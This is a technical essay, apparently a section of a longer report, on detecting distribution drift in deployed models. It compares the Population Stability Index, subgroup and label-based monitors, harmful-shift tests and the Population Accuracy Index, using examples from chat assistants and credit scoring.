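Some sensitive categories are this rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03 percent suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.05 percent contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, 0.01 percent was about 260,000 messages a day. Any of these categories could double and the PSI would still be far below 0.10.

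Sensitive uses can also grow as people get used to an assistant. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants used ChatGPT more over time for topics such as health and mental health.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect figures this low. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of dangerous requests and wrongly labels 0.1 percent of the others as dangerous. When the true share is 0.01 percent, it labels about 1,090 requests in a million as dangerous, but only 90 of them are. If the true share doubles, the number labeled dangerous rises to about 1,180. That difference is 1.9 standard errors, compared with 5.8 if the classifier made no errors, so a test at the 5 percent level would miss it about half the time. An increase in the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.11 percent would look much the same as a doubling of dangerous requests.

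If privacy rules allow it, people can read a random sample of 500 labelled requests from each period. The proportion that are truly dangerous would rise from about 8 to 15 percent, and samples of that size would usually reveal the difference.

Labelling one message at a time can also miss risk because, as OpenAI notes, the signs can be subtle and may appear across several messages. An operator may therefore need to label whole conversations.

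### Changes within a subgroup

A change can be large within one group of users and tiny overall. Suppose one region sends 2 percent of requests, and medical questions there rise from 5 to 25 percent while staying at 5 percent everywhere else. The PSI is 0.37 for that region but only 0.0003 for all traffic.

The same dilution affects a model's accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90 to 50 percent for 2 percent of users, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) presents DriftInspector, a method that checks subgroups separately. It finds every combination of attributes, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector, that covers at least 1 percent of the training data. It then compares the model's accuracy for each subgroup between a reference window and the current one, and flags a difference of more than five standard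 errors.

The tests of DriftInspector used census records and photographs of celebrities. Each run with a change altered the records of one randomly chosen subgroup, by changing the labels in the census data or blurring the photographs. DriftInspector missed 15 percent of the changes in the census data and 2 percent of those in the photographs. The tests also included seven methods that track only a model's overall accuracy. The one that best balanced missed changes against false alarms missed 25 percent of the changes in the census data and 12 percent of those in the photographs. Two others missed fewer of the changes in the photographs than DriftInspector did, but they raised far more false alarms. One of them, the Page-Hinkley test, missed only 1.5 percent but raised a false alarm in 57 percent of the runs without any change.

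The high threshold of five standard errors is necessary because the census data contain 192,099 subgroups. At the usual threshold of 1.96, an unchanged population would produce about 9,600 false alarms. At five, the expected number is about 0.1. But the high threshold also makes the method less sensitive in small subgroups. The smallest have only about 40 records in each window, so accuracy would have to fall from 95 percent to about 50 percent before the method flagged the change.

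DriftInspector requires outcome data, and its minimum subgroup share is 1 percent, a hundred times the share of the dangerous request type. Giobergia and de Alfaro leave subgroup monitoring without outcome data to future work.

Ackerman and colleagues had already proposed a method that needs no new outcomes. They use labelled data to find "weak slices", regions where a model makes unusually many errors, and then test whether each slice's share of new records has changed. They found an average of 187 slices in their census data, so they correct for multiple tests. The slices are in effect bins chosen for their importance to the model's accuracy. But a slice must contain enough errors to be statistically significant, which again excludes very rare cases.

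### Changes in how features combine

Two features can each keep the same distribution while the relation between them changes. Suppose 10 percent of requests come from users under 18 and 10 percent of requests are about medicine doses. If the two are unrelated, 1 percent of requests are from minors asking about doses. That share could rise to 5 percent without changing either feature's distribution, so the PSI for each would be zero. With four bins, one for each combination of the two features, the PSI would be 0.11.

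Microsoft's monitoring of its office assistant shows that scoring each feature separately can reveal little about such relations. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a system for an office suite with hundreds of millions of users. Engineers cannot read the users' requests, so a language model labels each one on 17 dimensions, such as intent, tone and output format, and software records four more, such as language and length. For each dimension, ProxyDrift computes the Jensen-Shannon distance between the distributions in real traffic and a test set, then converts it into an alignment score. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they are no closer than a random reshuffling of the shares would make them.

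Levit and colleagues generated one test set by drawing each dimension independently, which destroyed all the relations between dimensions and produced odd combinations such as legal documents in a casual tone. It still scored 0.897 overall, compared with 0.917 for a test set that preserved the strongest relations, and the system rates both as "good". The researchers attribute the small gain to the preserved relations, but the formula compares each dimension separately, so preserving relations can't raise the score directly. With only about 1,000 records in each set, the difference may be due to chance.

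An operator cannot check every combination of labels, because the 21 dimensions have about 3 × 10^17 possible combinations even if each request gets only one label per dimension. The 210 pairs of dimensions are manageable, although intent and subject area alone form 525 bins. An operator could check a few pairs that matter, such as age and medical requests. The approximate kernel test from the Trendyol study can detect changed relations between features without bins, but it produces a single number that does not identify the features involved.

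Ackerman and colleagues created this kind of drift by shuffling values within columns, which can produce records such as a ten-year-old with 12 years of education. Shuffling a column leaves its own distribution unchanged, so only slices that combine features can reveal it. About 90 percent of the slices in their census data combined two features, but none did in their mammography data, so the mammography slices could not have detected the shuffling itself.

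### How text becomes bins

An operator can sort free text by topic, as in the ChatGPT study, label it on several dimensions, as ProxyDrift does, or cluster it with software. The software usually works on embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and each cluster serves as a bin.

The way requests are grouped affects which changes are visible. Suppose software divides a million requests into 100 equal clusters, and all the dangerous requests fall into one of them along with harmless questions about chemistry. When the dangerous requests double, the cluster's share rises from 1.00 to 1.01 percent. With a million requests on each side, that increase is only 0.7 standard errors. In a bin of their own, the same requests gave a difference of 5.8 standard errors.

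*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) points out that grouping interactions into semantic classes treats everything within a class as equivalent. A bin for medical questions could keep the same share of interactions while users move from asking about colds to asking about overdoses.

Topic labels also miss changes in how people ask. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of real prompts from different periods and found that later prompts tended to be longer and to give explicit instructions about format. Their main similarity score, MAUVE, groups embeddings into clusters and can detect such changes. It averaged 0.61 between groups of users and 0.05 between places, compared with 0.96 for random splits. Language may explain part of the gap between places, because one of their examples from Paris is in French, although they meant to use only English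 prompts. If a type of prompt makes up 0.01 percent of the log, a sample of 1,000 prompts, the size they used, has about a 90 percent chance of missing it entirely.

Classifiers also tend to miss rare labels. Levit and colleagues had one model write requests from a set of labels and a second model label those requests. The second model usually identified common emotions correctly but often labeled rarer ones, such as curiosity and uncertainty, as "neutral". They then merged labels that the models confused and made other improvements, which together nearly halved the average mismatch. Merging makes labels more reliable, but it also removes distinctions that an operator might need.

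Finer categories hide fewer changes, but data labeled with them can't be compared directly with older data. OpenAI's researchers used 24 categories in 2025, whereas OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses 53. An operator who changes categories has to relabel the reference sample with the new classifier before comparing it with new data.

### What the PSI would have flagged in published usage data

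Usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic give shares at two dates, which is enough to compute the PSI.

| Comparison | Bins | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2024 to July 2025 | Five topics and a remainder | 0.24 |
| Claude, November 2025 to February 2026 | Work, personal use, coursework | 0.045 |
| Claude, same period | Ten most common tasks, everything else | 0.015 |

The ChatGPT figures come from Chatterji and colleagues. Besides the changes in writing and information-seeking, technical help fell from 12 to about 5 percent and multimedia rose from 2 to about 7 percent. Under Lewis's rule, an operator should investigate the resulting PSI of 0.24, and the true value could be above 0.25 because the published shares are rounded. If the change was steady, an operator who compared each month only with the previous one would have seen a PSI of about 0.002.

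An investigation might not have led to a new model. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help fell partly because programmers moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. Practical guidance contributed nothing to the PSI because its share stayed near 29 percent. That topic includes both tutoring and health advice, so a large shift from one to the other would not have shown up in the PSI.

For Claude, the PSI of 0.045 calls for no action. Work stayed at 46 percent of conversations, while coursework fell 7 points and personal use rose 7. But the fall in coursework differed between countries. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, it was 5 points where schools were in session and 12 points where students were on break. If coursework started at the overall level of 19 percent in the countries on break, the 12-point fall alone would give a PSI of 0.12 there. An operator who monitored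 countries separately would have investigated and found that students were on break.

Anthropic (2026) also reported that use of Claude had become more diverse. The ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of traffic, according to the news site The Decoder. This shift gives a PSI of 0.015, which is again too low to prompt action and doesn't show which less common tasks grew. If a dangerous request type had doubled from 0.01 to 0.02 percent of traffic during either company's period, it would have added only 0.00007 to the PSI.

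### Watching every category

Supporters of overall cut-offs reply that watching every rare category would again produce too many flags, and they are right if the operator watches all categories in the same way. With 300 categories and a million records on each side, a Bonferroni correction keeps false alarms rare. But a category with 1 percent of traffic would still trigger a flag whenever its share changed by about a twentieth, for example to 1.05 percent, and ordinary traffic routinely changes by more than that.

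Relative change is no better as a general filter. Anthropic found that recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, a larger relative change than the doubling of the dangerous type. Relative change is also noisy for rare categories. With a million records in each sample, a category whose true share stays at 0.01 percent would exceed a cut-off of 0.2 by chance in about 16 percent of checks.

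Stricter corrections reduce the false alarms but can also remove real findings. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), which is separate from the paper by Chatterji and colleagues, compares the topics of men's and women's conversations in each country. None of the differences that looked significant individually remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, though some may still have been real.

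### Separate tolerances for high-stakes categories

A better solution is to choose a few high-stakes categories in advance, give each its own tolerance, and use an overall measure for everything else. For rare categories, the tolerance should limit relative growth. For example, an operator might accept growth of up to 25 percent in the dangerous request type and flag an increase only when the 90 percent interval for the growth lies entirely above that limit.

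| Records in each sample | Dangerous requests | Interval for the ratio | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 to 20 | 1.06 to 3.78 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 100 to 200 | 1.64 to 2.45 | Yes |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1.88 to 2.13 | Yes |

This rule would raise roughly one false alarm every three years if the operator checked ten such categories every week, with a million independent records on each side, and none of the categories had changed.

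Real requests are not independent. A few people who each send dozens of messages could double the number in a rare category, so it helps to count users as well as messages. OpenAI publishes both figures for signs of psychosis or mania, which appear in 0.01 percent of messages but among 0.07 percent of weekly users. The operator should also compare the same days of the week, because Anthropic found that users seek emotional support and ask medical questions more at weekends.

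Giving important features extra weight in an overall score is a weaker safeguard than giving them their own tolerances. Experts at Microsoft give intent more weight than formality in ProxyDrift's score, but the score is still an average. If intent had five times the weight of each of the other 20 dimensions, and only intent fell from perfect alignment to zero while the others stayed perfectly aligned, the overall score would still be 0.8, which counts as good. (This ignores a further adjustment for overlapping dimensions.) A separate tolerance for intent would expose the failure.

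Nobody can name every danger in advance, which is the main weakness of a list. Reading a random sample of requests would rarely reveal a kind that occurs only once in ten thousand. Operators therefore also need to draw new categories from complaints, incident reports and safety specialists.

### What would settle the choice

An operator could take past incidents in which a change in inputs required action and compute the overall PSI and the change in the affected category for each, using the bins that existed at the time. If the overall PSI was high in nearly all of them, separate tolerances would add little. If many incidents involved small categories or subgroups, or changes inside a bin, an overall cut-off would be inadequate however low it was.

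Few operators will have enough incidents of this kind, so they also need an experiment. They could add known numbers of realistic dangerous requests to copies of real logs, raising the share from 0.01 to 0.02 percent in some weeks and leaving other weeks unchanged. The added requests should go through the same classifier as the rest, so that its errors affect the result. Operators would then count how many altered and unaltered weeks each method flagged. Levit and colleagues tested how closely artificial requests matched real traffic, which does not show how well each method detects such an increase.

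Someone would still have to judge whether the better detection justifies the extra work. If separate tolerances caught nine in ten of the added changes but led to two extra investigations a month, a company that expects serious harm from a missed change would probably accept that. An operator whose rarest requests carry little risk would not need separate tolerances.

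## Does input drift predict worse performance?

Input drift is a weak predictor of worse performance. When only the severity of a change varies, as when fog in front of a camera thickens, more drift usually means more errors. Across different kinds of change, the amount of drift is a poor guide to how much performance drops, and accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. An operator who can learn soon enough whether the model's answers were right therefore has good reason to track its errors instead.

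### Drift without harm and harm without drift

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue for watching errors. They argue that an alarm should ignore benign shifts, because needless alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to run. Meta's engineers, for example, silenced an alert that fired too often.

In one of their examples, a model sorts records into two classes, and the share of class 1 falls from 70 to 30 percent. The classes are so far apart that the best model for the original data would still be right 97.0 percent of the time after the shift, down from 97.9 percent. With two bins split midway between the classes, the PSI is about 0.61, more than twice the cut-off for considering a new model.

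The direction of the drift matters too. In their main simulation, the classes overlap, and class 1 starts at 25 percent of records. The table shows the error rates their formula gives for two possible changes. The PSI uses two bins, split where the model's prediction switches from one class to the other.

| Share of class 1 | PSI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (reference) | 0 | 87.3% |
| 10% | 0.06 | 91.3% |
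| 43% | 0.06 | 82.5% |

The model correctly classifies 94 percent of class 0 but only 67 percent of class 1, so its accuracy rises when class 0 becomes more common. The PSI is the same whether accuracy rises by 4 points or falls by 5.

If accuracy within each bin stays the same, input drift can lower overall accuracy by at most the net share of records that changed bins, multiplied by the gap between the most and least accurate bins. With ten equal bins, a PSI of 0.25 means that this net share is at most about a quarter. If the bins' accuracies range from 85 to 95 percent, overall accuracy can fall by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

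No such limit exists when accuracy changes inside the bins, as it does for the scorecard when a recession makes salaried applicants default more often. Du Pisanie and colleagues give two other examples. A marketing scorecard predicts who will accept an offer, but the result also depends on the agent who makes the call. A debt collection scorecard can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates are already making it harder for customers to pay.

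Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested networks on altered images. They blurred handwritten digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them, and checked whether the error rate rose by 10 points. Only moving the digits consistently caused such a rise, although a person would arguably find it the mildest change. They also added three levels of fog to small photographs and tested a model that lists possible labels for each image. Only the thickest fog consistently made the list miss the right label much more often.

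### A test for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needs labels, meaning the correct answers or later outcomes for at least some records. The operator chooses a tolerance ε for the rise in the error rate and then proceeds as follows:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled reference records that the model did not see in training, and compute an upper confidence limit U for the true rate.
2. As labels for current records arrive, compute the average error rate so far and a lower confidence limit L for its true value.
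3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

The lower limit, L, comes from a method that stays valid no matter how often the operator checks it. If the probability that U is wrong is at most 2.5 percent, and the probability that L is ever wrong is also at most 2.5 percent, then the probability of ever raising an alarm while the true average is within tolerance is at most 5 percent. This guarantee assumes that the records are independent, but they don't have to come from a single distribution, so it holds even while the inputs keep drifting.

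In the simulation with overlapping classes, the model is wrong on 12.7 percent of the original records. With 1,000 reference records, U is about 15.2 percent, 2.5 points above the measured rate. The tolerance is 5 points, so the operator raises an alarm only when L passes about 20.2 percent. If class 1 grows to 43 percent of records, the error rate rises to 17.5 percent, which is within the tolerance. If class 1 grows to 75 percent, the error rate rises to 26 percent. At that rate, an ordinary 95 percent limit would pass the threshold after about 150 labelled records, and a limit that allows for repeated checks would need more.

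The main weakness is that L tracks the average error since monitoring began. Suppose a model's error rate is 10 percent for two years, then jumps to 20 percent, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. With equal numbers of records each month, the average takes another two years to reach 15 percent. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This can cause occasional false alarms. The method guarantees only that the average wait for one is at least 1/δ time points, where δ is the error probability of each test. With weekly checks and δ = 0.05, that minimum is 20 weeks.

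*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) presents a method for tracking an error rate that may change over time while limiting false alarms. According to the paper, the method's safety assurances are limited because nobody can predict the next shift.

Kamulete (2022) defines harm differently in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, asking whether the new sample is worse than the reference rather than merely different. The test gives each record an outlier score, which measures how unusual the record is, and checks whether the new sample contains too many high scores. This needs no labels if the score depends only on the inputs, but the model doesn't necessarily get unusual records wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas add that an operator can run this test only once, for instance at the end of a year, not continuously.

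*WATCH* (2025) applies to models that give a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one with a stated probability. It counts a shift as benign if the sets still contain the right answer with that probability and don't grow to include every answer.

### Fewer labels, or none

Labels are often expensive, so operators would like to use a second model's guesses in their place. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines such guesses with a few true labels. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

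second model's estimate on unlabelled records + (true rate − second model's estimate) on labelled records.

Suppose an AI judge marks 8 percent of 10,000 unchecked answers as wrong. People check another 500 answers and find 12 percent wrong, while the judge marks 7 percent of them wrong. The judge's error rate is 5 points too low on the checked answers, so adding 5 points to the original 8 percent gives a corrected estimate of 13 percent. A poor judge makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided the 500 answers are a random sample of the same traffic.

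In the paper's image test, one labelled and 15 unlabelled images arrived at each step while the researchers gradually added noise. The average error passed the tolerance at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labels raised one at about step 800. In a question-answering test, the error passed the tolerance at step 280, and the combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the labels-only method. The guesses shortened the delay by about 20 percent in the first test and 12 percent in the second. The default settings accepted a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, and an operator who wanted a lower chance would wait longer for an alarm.

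The image test also included the method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) that uses no labels after deployment, and this method raised no alarm. Methods of this kind need assumptions about how accurate the guesses are, and nobody can check whether they still hold without labels.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second network to predict the first one's errors. In its test on photographs of celebrities, the second network explained only about a third of the variation in errors on the original data. An alarm based on the average predicted error came much later than one based on the true errors, but the delay was much smaller when the alarm used the share of records whose predicted error exceeded a cut-off. An inaccurate error predictor can therefore be useful, as long as it still identifies the worst cases after the shift.

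Drift can break that condition. The simplest estimate without labels comes from the model's own probabilities. For the scorecard in the recession example, this estimate would put the default rate at 3.2 percent, because the mix of applicants has not changed, while the true rate is 5.6 percent.

### Failing Loudly

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an influential early comparison of drift tests, shows that detected drift is only loosely connected to worse performance. Rabanser and colleagues altered two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They added noise, rotated and enlarged images, removed examples of one class, and made adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to make a classifier fail. They varied the strength of the changes and the share of images affected, then tested for drift at the 5 percent significance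 level using samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

The table shows how often Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, with a Bonferroni correction, detected a shift when comparing raw pixels and when comparing the classifier's probabilities for each class.

| Images in current sample | Raw pixels | Classifier's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% |
| 100 | 36% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 79% |

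Detecting small shifts took far more data than detecting large ones. Using the classifier's probabilities for 100 images, the tests detected 14 percent of small shifts and 82 percent of large ones. With 10,000 images, they detected 54 percent of small shifts and 100 percent of large ones.

In one experiment, the tests clearly detected a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate on the shifted data. The data were photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides, with one half-turn of angles as the reference and the other half-turn as the current sample. The tests also flagged the original split of the handwritten digits into training and test images, which is supposed to be random. The sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right than those in the test images (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), but this did not reduce accuracy either.

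Adversarial changes, by contrast, do great harm while barely altering the image. With 1,000 images, Rabanser and colleagues detected these changes 83 percent of the time from the classifier's probabilities. Without using the classifier, a kernel test on compressed versions of the images detected them only 40 percent of the time. When Pullu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026, testing each feature separately did not detect adversarial changes at any sample size. Comparing the model's outputs is therefore a better guide to this kind of harm than comparing its inputs. However, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt found that tests on a model's outputs become less sensitive when the model is less accurate.

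Rabanser and colleagues also proposed a way to judge whether a detected shift is harmful. They train a classifier to tell current records from reference records, pick the records it most confidently classifies as current, and have people label them. If the deployed model does badly on these records, the shift may be harmful. The method needs labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the records. However, it examines the most unusual records, so it can exaggerate the harm if most of the traffic has hardly changed.

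### Real drift without matching outcomes

All these experiments used shifts that the researchers created or selected, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens in deployment. Drift scores from real data are hard to interpret. *REDNET-ML* (Alhashemi, 2026) describes a model that uses satellite data to predict harmful algal blooms near coastal plants in Oman. When the model's risk scores for 2025 were compared with those for 2017 to 2024, the PSI at individual sites was between 1.4 and 5.2, up to twenty times the banks' higher cut-off, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was between 0.44 and 0.67. When Alhashemi pooled the sites, the PSI fell to about 0.79 because differences between sites partly cancelled out.

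Alhashemi reasonably concludes that alert thresholds set on older data may no longer work. But a change in the scores could mean that the model has become less accurate, or that it is still accurate and the risk of blooms has changed. Only records of confirmed blooms from 2025 could show which is the case, and Alhashemi notes that such records are sparse and often late.

### The Population Accuracy Index

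Taplin and Hunt (2019), in *The Population Accuracy Index*, tried to make an input check that measures harm without waiting for outcomes. Their index is the ratio of current to reference variance in the model's estimates, with 1.5 as the cut-off for a substantial change. For a linear model with one numerical input, it is

½ × (1 + D / V),

where V is the variance of the input in the reference sample and D is the average squared distance of current values from the reference mean. The reason is that a regression line is most precise near the middle of the data used to fit it.

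Taplin and Hunt give an example in which two opposite changes in an input both produce a PSI of about 0.25, although only the first gives a reason to doubt the model. In the first, the input's standard deviation grows by 60 percent, so the bank applies the model to many more customers with extreme values, and Taplin and Hunt's Population Accuracy Index is 1.78. In the second, the standard deviation shrinks by a third, so the customers are more typical than before, and the index is 0.73.

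The formula also explains the counterexample from du Pisanie and colleagues, in which the index is 0.86 although no old value recurs. The new values have an average squared distance of 1.45 from the old mean, less than the old variance of 2. But the index is based on the assumption that the relation is a straight line. The old data contain only two distinct values, too few to test that assumption, so the estimates could be precise but wrong.

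Du Pisanie and colleagues also object that a lower variance can be a sign of an unstable population. That is true, but Taplin and Hunt are asking a different question, whether the model still suits its customers. The objection that logistic regression has no simple formula is easier to answer, because Taplin and Hunt apply the index to the log-odds (the model's score before it is converted to a probability), where the ordinary formula for linear models works.

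The index has a more serious problem with categories. If a linear model estimates a separate average for each of B bins, the index becomes

(1/B) × Σ P_j / q_j,

where P_j and q_j are again the current and reference shares. When all the bins start out equal, the result is always 1, even if every current record falls into a single bin. When the bins are unequal, rare ones dominate. If a dangerous type of request doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 percent of traffic and everything else forms a second bin, the index is 1.5. That would be a useful warning, but it arises because the model learned from few such requests, not because they are dangerous. With 300 bins, the same doubling gives an index of only about 1.003.

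The index is also a ratio, so it can indicate a substantial change when the loss of precision is tiny. Suppose a bank fits a one-input model to 100,000 customers, of whom 5 percent default. The typical standard error of an estimated default probability is about 0.10 percentage points. At an index of 1.78, it rises to 0.13 points, which would hardly affect any lending decision.

### Why operators still watch inputs

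Some operators cannot wait long enough to track errors directly. A bank that scores 10,000 applicants a month will have scored 120,000 before it can count a full year of defaults for the first month's customers. Even the earliest defaults take about three months to appear. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have defaulted. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas can use late labels, but its alarms are then late too.

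An input check can reveal a broken data pipeline on the first day. Suppose a software update starts recording income in thousands, so that every applicant falls in the lowest of ten equal income bands. With a replacement share of 0.01 percent for each of the nine empty bands, the PSI is above 8, although Taplin and Hunt's index for the banded input is still 1. The bank can correct the error before making many bad decisions, without estimating how much accuracy it would have lost.

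The argument for input checks is weaker when an operator can pay for labels instead of waiting for them. The operator of a chat assistant, for example, can have people review a random sample of answers within days if privacy rules allow it. With 500 reviewed answers a month, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would detect a rise in the error rate from 10 to about 14 percent nine times in ten. Reviewers must be able to recognise a wrong answer, which is harder for medical advice than for arithmetic. A sample this small would miss failures that affect only a rare type of request.

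Input checks can also help an operator decide which answers to label when the labelling budget is limited. If the share of medical questions has doubled, the operator can have people review more answers to medical questions. To estimate the overall error rate, the operator then has to weight the error rate for each type of question by that type's actual share of traffic.

### What would settle it

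The best evidence would be a log of drift scores matched with later outcomes for many deployed models. Each month, operators would record the PSI, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and the drift in the model's outputs. Once the outcomes were known, they would compute the change in accuracy on that month's records. They could then count how often a PSI above 0.25 coincided with a drop in accuracy larger than the stated tolerance, and how many such drops occurred without any drift alarm.

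To test whether drift predicts worse performance, operators would have to keep the old model running in the background after an alarm. If a bank retires its model whenever the PSI passes the cut-off, nobody learns whether that model would have failed. Operators should also record the cause of each alarm, because broken data pipelines and changes in customers may have very different effects on accuracy.

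The study would need many models. With 200 independent months of high PSI, it could estimate the share that involved real harm to within about seven percentage points. Successive months from one model are not independent, and a recession can affect every bank's models at once, so the records should cover several industries and years. The analysis should also test whether the drift scores improve on a forecast based only on the latest known accuracy. If they don't, operators would still have a reason to check inputs for faults, but not to treat a high PSI as a sign that the model is getting worse.
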